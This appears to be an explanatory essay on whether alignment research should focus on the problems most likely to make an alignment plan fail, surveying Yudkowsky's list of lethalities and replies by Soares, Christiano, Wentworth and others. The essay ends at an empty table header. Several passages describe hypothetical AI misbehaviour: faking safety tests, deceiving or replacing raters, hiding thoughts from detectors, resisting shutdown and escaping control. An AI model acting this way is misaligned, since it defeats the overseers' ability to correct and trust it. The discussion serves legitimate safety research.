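# The case for aiming alignment research at whatever would make an alignment plan fail

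## What the argument says and who makes it

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want, and the research field that works on it. Researchers in the field worry mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and act across about as wide a range of subjects as a human can, and about the more capable systems that would come after it. Developers can notice when a present-day chatbot misbehaves and retrain it, but they might not get a second chance with a system far more capable than they are.

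The writers who started this debate set a low bar for success. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky says he would settle for an AGI that performs one enormous feat of engineering with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. His MIRI colleague Nate Soares adds in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that the difficulty is more technical than moral, because working out how to aim a powerful system at anything seems harder to him than choosing where to aim it.

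An alignment plan is a proposal for getting a very capable AI system to do what people want. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares attributes a simple one to an imaginary version of Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who had co-written work on truthful AI. Developers train the AI to tell the truth. Early on, they ask it whether it is plotting to deceive them and how to fix that, and they act on the answers. The plan assumes that developers know how to make a system truthful and that it will stay truthful as it becomes much more capable. Soares thinks nobody knows how to do the first or ensure the second. Such assumptions are part of the plan, and it can fail if one of them is false, even if every listed step goes well.

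### Training and distribution shift

Developers do not write a modern AI model's behaviour line by line. They start with a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters, which begin more or less at random. They choose a loss function, a formula that gives each output a number, higher for worse outputs. In the first stage of a language model's training, for example, the loss is high when the model assigned a low probability to the word that actually came next. Calculus then yields the gradient, which tells, for every parameter, how a small nudge would change the loss. The training program moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. One step looks like this:

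$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss on a batch of examples, and η for a small number that sets the step size. Gradient descent repeats this step many times. Later stages of training often replace the fixed right answer with a reward, such as a person's rating or whether code passes its tests, but they still use gradients to adjust the parameters.

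This procedure keeps whatever parameter values score well on the training examples, regardless of why. Two networks can reach the same low loss by different means, and the formula doesn't favour the one that works as its developers intended.

The difference appears under distribution shift, when the situations a system is used in differ from those it was trained on. Suppose a hospital wants a program that spots collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the training images with collapsed lungs show patients already being treated with a chest drain, which is easier to detect than the collapse itself. A network that learns to detect drains gets a low loss in training. It continues to do well on treated patients but misses collapsed lungs in untreated patients, the ones the doctors needed it for. Soares discusses this kind of case with Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, who research how an AI's objective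 should change when its picture of the world does.

The shift that matters for alignment is from weak systems to strong ones. Developers can safely train and test only a system that is too weak to do irreparable harm, so its good behaviour has to carry over to conditions in which it could do such harm. Yudkowsky's list relies heavily on the claim that by default it will not carry over, and Soares uses the term "sharp left turn" for the moment when a system's abilities extend far beyond its training but its good behaviour does not.

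Several kinds of research bear on this argument. Interpretability research tries to reverse-engineer trained networks so that people can see what a model is computing instead of guessing from its outputs. Agent foundations, which MIRI pioneered, is theoretical work on what goals, agents and optimisation are. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano's organisation, works on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when the evidence people can see is misleading. Much of the field studies training methods for current models, such as better ways to rate their answers or to stop them from gaming their tests.

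### The argument, and the advice against it

The argument is that alignment researchers should work on the problem most likely to make a plan for safe advanced AI fail, even when other problems are easier to make progress on.

Plenty of sensible research advice is to solve the tractable parts first instead. A commenter on Johannes Mayer's *Focus on the Hardest Part First* gives the usual reasons. Solving the easy parts makes it clearer what remains, and solving easier versions of a hard problem builds the tools and intuition needed for the hard one. The commenter adds that a problem is important only if there is a reasonable way to attack it, however grave the consequences of leaving it alone. Mayer agreed that this was good advice and thought it compatible with his own.

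Cotton-Barratt himself gave a more personal reason in his reply to Soares. His work on truthful AI was never meant to solve the hard part, and he accepted that someone might blame him for that choice, though not for missing the point. He did not yet see the hard part clearly, and he thought tackling it directly this early was too likely to produce work he would later judge irrelevant. He preferred to work on things around it and check back from time to time. He compared this to the "rising sea" of the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who liked to build up the surrounding theory until a problem became easy to solve.

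The argument also assumes something about how machine learning makes progress. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older post, argues that nearly all advances in deep learning have come from experiment, often through crude tricks, and that alignment will probably come the same way. If that is right, theoretical depth is the wrong basis for choosing research problems.

### Three strengths of the claim

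People who say "work on the hard part" can mean quite different things by it.

Mayer's version of the argument addresses an individual researcher whose agenda requires solving subproblems A, B and C. A is manageable, gives quick feedback and may even be fun. C looks so hard that the researcher is not sure of solving it at all. If C stays unsolved, the agenda fails and the time spent on A is lost, so Mayer considers it a mistake to avoid C by working on A. Mayer accepts work on A that helps with C or shows how tractable C is, but objects to choosing A because C is frightening. In the discussion under the post, Mayer added that the advice applies only to problems where success requires solving every part. Mayer expects the same mistake to be common outside AI too.

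Soares's claim is about where additional researchers should work, given where the existing ones are. He compares alignment to mastering a scientific field, which humanity has done many times, and does not think it extraordinarily difficult. He says he is pessimistic, forecasting "death by problem not assailed", because he sees almost nobody working on the parts he considers most central. In the follow-up post, he reviewed about a dozen research directions and concluded that most of them either assume the central problem away or try to get by without solving it.

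Soares's recommendations are fairly mild. He endorses work on other real problems, and he wants humanity to put more effort into interpretability, though he doubts that it will settle the matter. He is glad that some people try to design plans in which nobody ever has to solve the hard problem, though he does not count this as attacking the problem itself. He does not ask newcomers to share his taste in approaches. If there were a hundred largely unrelated agendas, each of which would solve the core problem if it worked, he would think the odds might be favourable, even if he expected each one to fail. The case for working on the core depends on how many people already do so. If half the field moved to it next year, the next recruit might do more good somewhere else.

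His diagnosis of the field is harsher than his recommendation. He writes that the large majority of the field, weighted by hours worked, is not trying to solve the problems he expects to kill everyone, and that some newcomers end up making AI more capable through work that is only superficially about alignment. This comes close to a field-wide version of the claim, that most current work is misdirected.

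The alignment researcher John Wentworth holds the field-wide version of the argument outright. In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, he writes that by far the most common failure among self-described alignment researchers is looking for clever ways to avoid hard things. Most often, he sees them propose leaving the hard parts to some future AI and "just" aligning that AI. He argues that when a way around the hard parts fails, the field is no closer to solving them, which would explain why so little alignment research builds on earlier alignment research. In a later post, *The Field of AI Alignment*, he says he had hoped for some years that the field would settle on shared methods and speed up, and he declares that hope "basically dead". The post opens with the joke about the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see. "Streetlighting" has become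 the usual word for working on a problem because progress on it is easy, whether or not it matters.

A researcher who writes as tsvibt, and who spent about a decade on the core problem, is blunter still. tsvibt, in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, says that most people in the field do not do real alignment research. Pressed by a commenter to say what would count, tsvibt offered a comparison with trying to reach the Moon from the technology of ancient Greece:

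- Most current alignment research is like drawing nicer sketches of the Moon with the naked eye.
- Some interpretability is like learning to grind stone, which could lead in time to telescopes and other lenses. Those would not get anyone to the Moon, but they would help.
- Most agent foundations is like mathematicians amusing themselves. It does build towards calculus, which a Moon shot needs, and it takes a very long time.
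- The thing that would get there within a century is something that, as far as tsvibt knows, nobody has found.

In the same exchange, tsvibt says that some mainstream work is good research, and that work which makes the risks of AI plain to outsiders is arguably worth more at the margin than alignment research proper, because it helps to slow the building of AGI. tsvibt considers stopping AGI from being built more important than solving alignment. The criticism is therefore about whether a project brings anyone closer to an aligned AGI, and a project that doesn't can still be worth doing. People have also become pessimistic about research that did try to address the core of the alignment problem. A commenter under *The Field of AI Alignment* recalls that MIRI, having articulated and promoted agent foundations, essentially declared defeat, and that many people concluded that any similar work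 was doomed.

A related complaint is that mainstream alignment research is harmful as well as irrelevant. According to *What just happened?*, a style of "pragmatic alignment" helped the three leading AGI companies push ahead in the name of safety, until the distinction between alignment and capabilities research lost most of its meaning. This is a separate claim, because someone could accept it and still think that researchers should begin with tractable problems.

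The three versions also require different amounts of evidence. Mayer's requires a researcher to be honest about a single agenda. Soares's requires someone to identify the core of the whole alignment problem and show that too few people work on it. Wentworth and tsvibt must also show that work elsewhere adds little to solving the core. A reader can therefore consistently take Mayer's advice and reject Wentworth's verdict.

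### The posts of 2022 and the people who answered them

The argument took its present form in the summer of 2022, in posts on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the field argues in public. The people involved had already been debating for some time. MIRI (2021) had published logs of long, informal chats about AI, which began with how hard alignment is. The participants included Yudkowsky, Christiano, Rohin Shah of DeepMind, and Richard Ngo, who moved to OpenAI around then.

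Yudkowsky published his list of 43 reasons to expect disaster on 5 June 2022, and Christiano answered on 19 June with a long account of where he agreed and disagreed. Also in June, Soares published *A central AI alignment problem*, which devotes a whole post to a point from Yudkowsky's list, according to *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate. Soares wrote that he hoped the post would lead new researchers to work on the central problems. In July he published a survey of other people's plans, written mostly as imaginary dialogues with their authors, and warned that he was probably misunderstanding some of them. MIRI (2022) later collected the list and both of Soares's posts. Wentworth's *Principles* was in circulation by early August, and DeepMind's alignment team published its opinions of Yudkowsky's arguments on 12 August.

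Yudkowsky is one of the critics of the field as a whole. He writes that it has filled up with people who choose problems they can appear to succeed at, and that another billion dollars would buy mostly noise.

Shah conceded to Soares that the plans under discussion do little to address a sharp left turn. Shah thinks such a turn is unlikely and works on alignment for the futures he expects.

Ngo's position is nearer the middle. In *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* he describes how trained systems could come to pursue goals that carry over into new environments, so he shares much of the worry. But he objected to Soares's confidence, gave Soares's view perhaps a 20% chance of being right, and kept several other possibilities open.

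Christiano, who once led the alignment team at OpenAI, is the hardest to classify because he follows much of the advice. He says ARC looks over a whole plan and picks the step most likely to fail. But he wants the difficulty described concretely, as a story about how a particular method fails on a particular kind of AI system. In 2022 he did not think Soares's "sharp left turn" met that standard. He suspected that its vagueness hid serious holes in the argument, and he asked for examples.

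## What counts as a failure point

Christiano looks for the step most likely to fail, but most plans have dozens of uncertain steps, and only a few of them could ruin the whole plan. A failure point is a part of an alignment plan that must hold for the plan to work, and that probably won't hold unless someone solves it. The writers in this debate seldom define the idea more closely, but what they write about "hard bits" and "central" problems comes down to four conditions:

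1. The plan cannot work without this part.
2. There is good reason to expect the part to fail.
3. Nobody will fix it in the ordinary course of things, whether by default, through other people's work or by correcting it later.
4. If it fails, there is no way back.

### What the conditions exclude

A part of a plan isn't necessary if it only improves the plan's chances or has a working substitute. Substitutes matter because AI companies increasingly favour "defence in depth", which means stacking safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail at once. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) works through the arithmetic. A single safeguard that fails one time in a hundred is riskier than ten that each fail one time in ten, provided the ten fail independently, because the risk of all ten failing is then $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. In that case no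 single safeguard is necessary. If all ten fail under exactly the same conditions, the risk is one in ten and nine of them add nothing.

Real cases lie in between. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a condition that defeats all ten safeguards at once. Adding more safeguards of the same sort cannot bring the risk below 1%, so that shared condition is the plan's failure point.

A failure point must be a part that will probably fail, which excludes parts that are essential but reliable. Every plan needs computers that add correctly, for example, but nobody does alignment research on that. Researchers differ on how likely failure has to be. Dung and Mai use the term "failure mode" for any condition that gives a technique a non-negligible chance of failing. Tracking these conditions makes sense when the risk is catastrophic, but counting them all as failure points would include much of any plan.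 Soares means something stronger, since he expects good behaviour to break down by default. Ngo is much less confident of this, so he could list the same item as only a serious risk. Calling something a failure point is therefore partly a forecast, and two people can disagree about it even if they agree on every detail of the plan.

Companies will work on some faults even if they never think about catastrophe. For example, they train chatbots on people's ratings partly to stop them insulting customers. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it. Dai argues that they are unlikely to release a system while a legible problem is plainly unsolved, but won't delay a release over a problem that is obscure or in a common blind spot. Dai concludes that work on legible problems can do harm, because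 it can bring the release forward while illegible problems remain.

A commenter under Dai's post doubted the premise, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". One contract is weak evidence of how leaders usually behave, but it shows that a visible problem can go unfixed. A visible problem can therefore still be a failure point, though Dai is surely right that hidden ones are more likely to be.

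Later correction means that developers notice a fault and repair it before the plan depends on it, while recovery comes afterwards. When the hospital's X-ray program misses collapsed lungs, patients are harmed, but the hospital can recover by withdrawing the program and training a better one. The alignment argument is about the first critical try, when an AI is first able to cause a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to try again.

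The same condition excludes plans that merely disappoint. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) separates two goals: keeping control of AI, and getting access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far better than any expert at nearly every mental task. He calls achieving only the first "costly non-failure". If a plan yields an AI too restricted to be of much use, people can try again. But he adds that one of the benefits would be help with making later systems safe, so a world without that help may not stay safe for long.

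### Ideas it is easy to confuse with

The hardest known problem may be one that no plan needs to solve. Soares considers it hopeless to define goodness by hand, but this doesn't worry him because he would give the first AGI a simple, limited task and leave the larger question to some later process for working out what people value.

Viktor Rehnberg raised the same issue in a comment under *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*. He suggested first choosing the easier route to a good outcome, then looking for hard problems along it. He guessed that extra effort would often be best directed at the hardest of the parts that route needs, because those are the least likely to be solved otherwise. Wentworth replied that those are exactly what he means by the hard parts. On this view, difficulty matters mainly as a sign that nobody else will do the work.

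An issue can be important without being a failure point. Carlsmith's definition of success requires only that some people could safely use superintelligent AI for good, so it could be met even if a totalitarian regime used the AI mostly for ill. He also thinks AIs may deserve moral consideration. Both issues might matter as much as alignment, but a plan for getting an AI to do what people want can succeed without resolving either.

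Strategic planners have a similar idea, the risky assumption. RAND, an American research institute, published a method for finding the assumptions an organisation has forgotten it is making. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) looks for assumptions that are both vulnerable and "load-bearing", meaning that the plan would have to change significantly if they were false. Planners then choose signposts that would warn them of trouble, and prepare actions to protect the assumption or to hedge in case it fails. This comes close to the first two conditions. But a company whose riskiest assumption turns out false usually survives to write a new plan. The assumption becomes a failure point only if no signpost would appear in time and no hedge would be enough.

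Shared subproblems block many different plans. *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* (Wentworth, 2022) calls them robust bottlenecks, and gives the example of someone in 1940 who wants to build an electronic amplifier out of solid material instead of vacuum tubes. Nobody knew how, and the first attempts had failed for unknown reasons. Wentworth would have worked on building prototypes quickly, seeing the electric fields inside them, and finding out which variables to control when a result looked odd. That work would have helped on almost any path, and might have shown early how much the purity of the silicon matters. But a shared subproblem isn't necessarily dangerous, because even if a hundred plans need the same measuring instrument, somebody may be about to build it.

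### One plan or every plan

If a problem would make only one plan fail, the people pursuing that plan have a reason to work on it, as Mayer advised, but everyone else has a reason to choose a different plan. Advising a whole field to work on a problem makes sense only if switching plans wouldn't avoid it. Soares therefore has to make the larger claim that his central problem is one that "every viable alignment plan will probably need to grapple with".

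It is hard to know this about plans that nobody has thought of yet. Wentworth offers two kinds of evidence for his own candidate, the question of how an AI's concepts correspond to human ones. First, people who started from different agendas were converging on it, including Christiano and the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant. Second, Wentworth's research priorities hardly changed when he switched from planning to aim an AI at human values to aiming for corrigibility, meaning an AI's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. This is suggestive, but these researchers read one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently.

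Dung and Mai are more systematic. They check seven alignment techniques against seven failure modes that could affect techniques of very different designs. The techniques include training on people's ratings, having AIs debate in front of a human judge, and editing a model's internal representations directly. Six of the seven techniques are vulnerable to the same failure mode, in which a system learns to behave well in training but what it has learned generalises dangerously to other situations.

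The exception is Scientist AI, a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. It is an exception because it doesn't depend on training a goal-seeking system to behave. But Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so developers would have strong reasons not to choose it. Dung and Mai present their analysis as exploratory and theoretical, and although seven examples can show that well-known plans share a weakness, they can't show that every possible plan must share it.

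There may also be no common obstacle to find. Wentworth (2025), in *so you want to make marginal progress*, tells a parable about seven friends planning a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles before online maps. Alice looks for the main route. Another friend plans the stretch between two towns near the coast, but that work is wasted when Alice chooses an inland motorway. A third notices that the mountains north of Los Angeles have only a couple of easy passes and plans the way from each to the hotel, which turns out to be useful.

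The parable depends on there being a main route for Alice to find. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that in many fields, such as medicine, computer chess and improving AI with current methods, most of the work consists of making small, largely independent parts slightly better. Wentworth answered that these are fields where somebody has already solved the central problem. They disagree on this because they disagree about whether today's methods will last. Wentworth finds it extremely obvious that a new paradigm will replace them before superintelligence arrives, and Greenblatt does not think one will clearly be needed before AIs take over the research. If Greenblatt is right, much more of the current piecemeal work will still be useful when it is needed.

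### Attacking, routing around and assuming away

A proposal attacks a failure point if the proposed work would solve it. It routes around the failure point if it gives a reason why nobody will have to solve it. It assumes the failure point away if it depends on the problem being absent or already solved but gives no reason to think so.

Soares tests for the first of these by asking whether a proposal would address the hard problem "if it succeeded by its own lights", regardless of how likely it is to succeed. Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, for instance, relies on the idea that very different minds would arrive at the same concepts, so that people could find those concepts inside an AI. Soares doubts the idea, but the work passes his test because, if it succeeded, people would have a large part of what they need to direct an AI at something they chose.

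For this test, a plan's success has to mean that the work goes as described, not just that the hoped-for result arrives. Soares grants that building a highly capable AI that predictably answers truthfully would be an enormous advance, since it would mean keeping a powerful system aimed at something. If achieving that result counted as the plan succeeding, the truthful-AI plan would pass the test, and so would a one-line proposal to "build an aligned AI". The truthful-AI plan fails because its steps begin after somebody has already made the AI truthful.

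Soares's example of routing around a problem is Eric Drexler's proposal to divide AI into narrow services, none of which pursues long-term goals of its own. Soares doubts it will work. Carlsmith is more open to such approaches. In his terms, people *avoid* the alignment problem if they never build superintelligent agents. They *handle* it if they build such agents but can safely use them only for limited tasks, such as mathematics, or under tight restrictions. They *solve* it if they can safely use the agents' main abilities.

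Carlsmith counts avoiding or handling a problem as ways of not failing, and either could still bring most of the benefits, for example with help from narrower AIs or enhanced human minds. A good way to avoid the problem is then worth about as much as a solution, for as long as nobody builds the thing being avoided. But as a commenter under *Principles* noted, nobody can hope to find an adequate way around the hard parts without a good grasp of where they are.

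The charge that a plan assumes a problem away is harder to settle, because it depends on whether the problem exists. Researchers who expect good behaviour to carry over to stronger systems leave out a step for making it carry over, and if they are right, their plan doesn't need one. Soares says it is fine not to believe in the problem, but he asks for the reasons. He won't let people replace a plan with the thought that the problem may turn out to be easy.

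### Diamonds, strawberries and mislabelled faces

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asks how to write a program that would make as much diamond as physically possible, given a computer of any finite size. He picked diamond because its definition is clear: carbon atoms with covalent bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms. He scores a possible history of the universe by the total time that carbon atoms spend in that state, which comes to

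$$U = \sum_{c} \int \mathbf{1}[c \text{ has bonds to exactly four carbon atoms}] \, d\tau$$

Here *c* runs over all the carbon atoms, τ is time measured along each atom's path, and the bracketed term is 1 while the atom has those bonds and 0 otherwise.

With this goal, nobody has to put human values into a formula or worry about loopholes that let something other than diamond score well, but other difficulties remain. The agent is a physical machine inside the world it is changing, so its goal has to survive changes to the agent itself and pass intact to any further agents it builds. The goal also refers to carbon atoms. If the agent discovered that physics works quite differently from the way its programmers described it, it would need a way to tell what counts as a carbon atom under the new physics. Yudkowsky calls this problem ontology identification.

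Trying to design an AI that maximises diamond can help researchers find a failure point. Making diamond is not itself a failure point of any plan, since nobody needs a diamond maximiser and a successful one would presumably turn people into diamond too. But if researchers cannot aim a system even at diamond, the complexity of human values cannot be the only obstacle, and they lack something that every plan for a powerful goal-directed AI requires. Christiano commented that he doubted the diamond problem was much easier than the one people care about. That would make it a poor intermediate step, but it would also suggest that human values add little to the difficulty, which fits Soares's view that aiming an AI at all is harder than choosing the target.

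In Yudkowsky's strawberry task, an AI must put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells but not their molecules, and then do nothing else. According to Soares, copying the cells takes great ability, making strawberries rather than something else shows that people can direct the system, and stopping shows that it is corrigible or has a detailed understanding of what people mean by inaction.

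Not all of these requirements meet the four conditions for a failure point. Ability doesn't, because AI companies are already working on it as hard as they can. If Soares is right that direction will fail by default, it is a failure point for every plan that uses such a system. Stopping is less clear, because only some plans require it. A plan like Soares's does, since the first AGI has to do a limited job and then hand over control. But a good outcome doesn't always require an AI that stops, because one that cared about people might have good reason not to stop while some of them were dying.

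Armstrong and Gorman trained an image classifier on labelled pictures of faces in which the expression always matches a word written across the face. The classifier then receives unlabelled pictures in which the expression and the word conflict, such as a smiling face with "SAD" written on it. It detects that either feature could explain the training labels and prompts a person to choose the intended one.

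This kind of confusion is not a failure point for the classifier itself, because mistakes are easy to undo and companies will pay for algorithms that don't misbehave in new situations. Armstrong's larger plan relies on that demand to bring the method into wide use, after which it would be upgraded until it can align an AGI. The upgrade is the larger plan's failure point. Soares thinks that asking about unclear cases is a fine tool once an AI is trying to do what people mean, but that it tells us little about how to make an AI try to do that. Gorman answers that nobody knows when or where superintelligence will arise, so researchers have to scale the problem down to something they can study today, and she hopes that some of the methods will carry over. Whether the work passes Soares's test depends on what he assumes it would achieve if it succeeded. A classifier that asks good questions would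 not address the problem, but a general way to keep an AI's goals in step with its changing picture of the world might well do so.

### The developer who rushes

Suppose a developer knows how to align its new system, but the work would take six months. A competitor is three months behind, so the developer skips it. The plan depended on the developer using this knowledge, and competition gave good reason to expect that it wouldn't. If nobody else steps in and the system then escapes control for good, all four conditions hold even though no technical problem was left unsolved.

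Dung and Mai list developers' low willingness or ability to bear the "safety tax" among their general failure modes. The tax is the money, time or performance given up to make a system safe. For example, a rule to build nothing more capable than the AI of 2010 would prevent catastrophe, but many developers would break it. Scientist AI and a method in which people break each task into pieces for AI helpers have the fewest failure modes in their analysis, but both share this weakness because their safety tax is high. Dung and Mai conclude that making developers more willing and able to bear the tax is crucial, and that this is largely a matter for politics.

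Yet the argument for working on failure points is nearly always about technical ones. One reason is the division of labour. Koen Holtman, commenting under *Principles*, named influencing policy as one of the big problems that alignment researchers avoid. Rehnberg agreed, but remarked that the site was called the Alignment Forum, not the AI safety forum. Soares gives further reasons. He writes that enough technical mastery might in principle substitute for political solutions. He accepts that good enough global coordination would win, but judged in 2022 that the world was nowhere near it. And even if developers formed an alliance, its leaders would still have to tell good alignment plans from bad ones.

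The division of labour is a fair reason for giving technical advice to people with technical training. But the judgement that coordination is out of reach fits badly with the rest of the argument, which is that technical researchers shouldn't set a problem aside because it looks intractable. The claim about substitution could justify the restriction to technical problems, because politics isn't necessary if technical mastery can do its job.

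That claim holds only if safety adds little burden. Carlsmith uses the phrase "adequately competitive safety" for methods whose added burden is small enough, given the actual competition, that nobody loses control of AI. If a method adds more burden than that, the plan depends on developers' restraint. Carlsmith also points out that a careful developer could solve the alignment problem too late, after a less careful one has already let a rogue AI loose.

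## Lists of lethal difficulties

Yudkowsky's 2022 list is the best-known attempt to write down everything that would make an alignment plan fail. It includes both technical problems and political ones, such as careless rivals. He presents the 43 items as true answers to various false beliefs about why people would survive AGI. Most of them respond to a way to avoid disaster that someone has proposed.

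He asks only that a plan have a significant chance of leaving any survivors. He thinks anyone who met this low standard could probably cut the risk of extinction below 5% with only slightly more effort. In his view, current plans fail even this standard and would almost certainly lead to everyone's death.

He also says that none of this is impossible. He thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple methods that work, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares the situation to early neural networks. For decades most researchers passed signals between layers through a complicated S-shaped function called the sigmoid, which made networks with many layers hard to train. Then they adopted a much simpler function, max(x, 0), which works far better. He expects the first dangerous AI to arrive before alignment researchers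 have found their own simple methods that work.

### What is on the list

Items 1 to 9 are reasons somebody has to align a powerful system soon. Items 10 to 15 are about carrying good behaviour from safe training into dangerous use, and items 16 to 24 are about giving a system the goals its makers intended. Items 25 to 33 are about how hard it is to see what an AI is thinking and check its work. In items 34 to 36, Yudkowsky rejects schemes such as locking an AI up or playing several AIs off against each other. The last seven items are complaints about the field.

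Item 3 says that alignment has to work on the first critical try, and Yudkowsky writes that practically all of the lethality comes from this. An AI has reached the dangerous level if, for example, it could design microscopic machines that build other machines, get onto the internet without permission and pay someone to mix the ingredients. There is also a deadline, because he expects five more groups to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. He thinks that either limit alone, a single try or a deadline, would be terrifying by historical standards, and that humanity faces both.

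The deadline leads to the "pivotal act" of item 6. Yudkowsky thinks the first group with an aligned AGI must use it for one very large task that stops everybody else from building an unaligned one. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He uses it to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be, and doesn't recommend doing it. He also tests other people's plans by asking how they would align a system that could destroy all the GPUs. He finds that many of them produce a system that is either too weak to do it or too hard to align.

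Items 16 and 17 concern what training puts inside a system. Natural selection favoured whatever spread people's genes, but people didn't end up wanting that, and they invented contraception. Yudkowsky expects the same mismatch from gradient descent, because it also selects only for results. He writes that nobody has a general method for putting a chosen inner property into a trained system, or for verifying that it is there. Better ratings wouldn't help enough, because an AI that wants high ratings can get them by deceiving or replacing its raters (item 18), and even honest raters make systematic errors, which a good enough learner will also learn (item 20).

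Item 24 of Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" distinguishes two targets for alignment. The first is an AI that wants what humanity would want after long reflection, so that it could safely act without supervision. He thinks this is too complicated to teach on the first try. The second is a corrigible AI, which would let people correct it or shut it down. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to resist this, since a robot can't fetch the coffee if it has been switched off (item 23). He compares corrigibility training to teaching a system arithmetic until it grasps how addition works, and then training it to answer 555 to 222 + 222. The system might comply on its training examples, but he expects the exception to fail on unfamiliar problems. MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to get shut down.

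The closing items are about how researchers choose what to work on. Yudkowsky writes that in most fields, optimistic newcomers find the problems harder than they expected and become cynical veterans who can warn the next generation. In alignment, the first major failure would leave no one to learn from it, so he wants researchers to adopt now the pessimism they would otherwise learn later. He thinks they instead pick problems where they can look successful. He adds that a civilisation on course to survive would have had a written plan decades ago, and that its key people would look for the holes in their own proposals rather than leave that to him.

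### Which items come first

Suppose a plan depends on solving ten problems in time, each with an independent 80% chance of success. The plan works with probability $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. If researchers solve one of the ten for certain, the probability rises to $0.8^{9}$, or about 13%. So if every item on a long list is lethal on its own, solving one barely helps, and the list gives no basis for choosing which one. A reader could just as well conclude that researchers should spread out across the problems, or that nobody should build AGI.

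Yudkowsky's items are not independent, however, and no single plan has to face all of them. Item 32 counts only against training an AI to imitate human reasoning. Item 27 applies only if developers train a system against a detector of bad thoughts, which may teach it to hide them. A plan also needs just one of the two targets in item 24.

Other items depend on earlier ones. If the world could simply decide not to build AGI, contrary to item 4, nobody would need a powerful AI to stop others from building it. If a weak system could do that job, contrary to item 5, nobody would have to run one capable of killing everyone. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), in which members of the team rated the list, includes a comment agreeing with item 5 on the assumption that item 4 is true, and others agreeing with items 8 and 9 if item 5 is true.

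The item furthest upstream is political. Among the technical items, item 17 is the best candidate for a problem most plans must face. If developers could install a chosen goal and confirm it was there, they would have much less to fear from flawed ratings or a system that only pretends to behave. They would still have to choose the goal well and make sure it lasted as the system grew more capable.

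The need to succeed on the first critical try affects every plan and makes the other problems lethal. Researchers can't solve it the way they could solve those problems, but they can prepare by learning as much as possible beforehand. Christiano disagrees mainly about how much they can learn.

### Learning before the critical try

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepts much of the list. He agrees that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, partly because people gravitate to the most tractable problems, and that relatively few researchers are effectively focused on the problems that matter most for survival. He also agrees that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try.

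But Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of sliding from the claim that alignment must work on the first critical try to the claim that nobody can learn about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano thinks people can learn a lot by building small models of alignment failures, working towards standards of interpretability that they cannot yet meet, and tackling open theoretical questions. He worries that nothing forces them to do this work. Companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so they could push ahead to AGI with the problem unsolved. He concludes that having to succeed on the first critical try makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific one much less.

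The accusation is unfair to item 3, where Yudkowsky says that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. The real disagreement is over item 13, in which Yudkowsky considers an AI that behaves well to fool its developers. If this problem comes about midway in the order in which alignment problems naturally appear, about half of them will appear only after it. Christiano replies that researchers can study this kind of deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, everyone dies whatever the other problems are, and if they succeed, they can study the others next. The order therefore makes little difference to the overall odds.

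Yudkowsky had already acknowledged that people might provoke later problems early, in weak systems. He thought this would help only if they foresaw all the dangerous problems, managed to provoke them, and found solutions that still worked on powerful systems. Christiano's argument shows that deception needn't hide all the other problems, but not that the remaining ones will appear while it is still safe to study them.

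Christiano also denies that alignment methods will have to survive one drastic jump, since developers keep training their systems as the systems gradually improve. In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a LessWrong user called lc, who is not an alignment researcher, develops this point, arguing that methods that worked on GPT-3 don't have to work on GPT-5.4 so long as developers can handle each small step between models. A commenter replied that danger may grow less smoothly than ability. It could stay at zero through many small steps and then start to climb. A model only slightly better than the last might be the first that could fake its safety tests and tamper with the training of its successors. Gradual progress therefore gives developers more practice before the first critical try but doesn't remove it.

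Christiano thinks Yudkowsky also chose some wrong items. He says ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge describes at least ten difficulties as severe as the roughly twenty technical ones on Yudkowsky's list. He thinks about half of the ten overlap with Yudkowsky's and the rest are, if anything, more important, because they arise for plans that people might really use. One of the ten is that bad actions may have no consequences people can recognise for many years, by which time the world may be too complex for them to judge. Both men expected serious trouble but drew up rather different lists, which suggests that each list partly reflects the plans its author had in mind.

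*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023) traces the dispute to differing views on how fast AI will improve, whether researchers can align AGI by adapting present-day methods, and what kinds of argument are worth considering. Only the first two questions are about AI, which may be why the two men agreed on many items but drew very different conclusions.

### How DeepMind's team rated the items

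Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team went through the list item by item. They reported the most agreement on nine items and the most disagreement on four, and they called sixteen the most controversial. They put the other fourteen in none of these categories.

| Subject | Items | Most agreement | Most disagreement | Most controversial | None of these |
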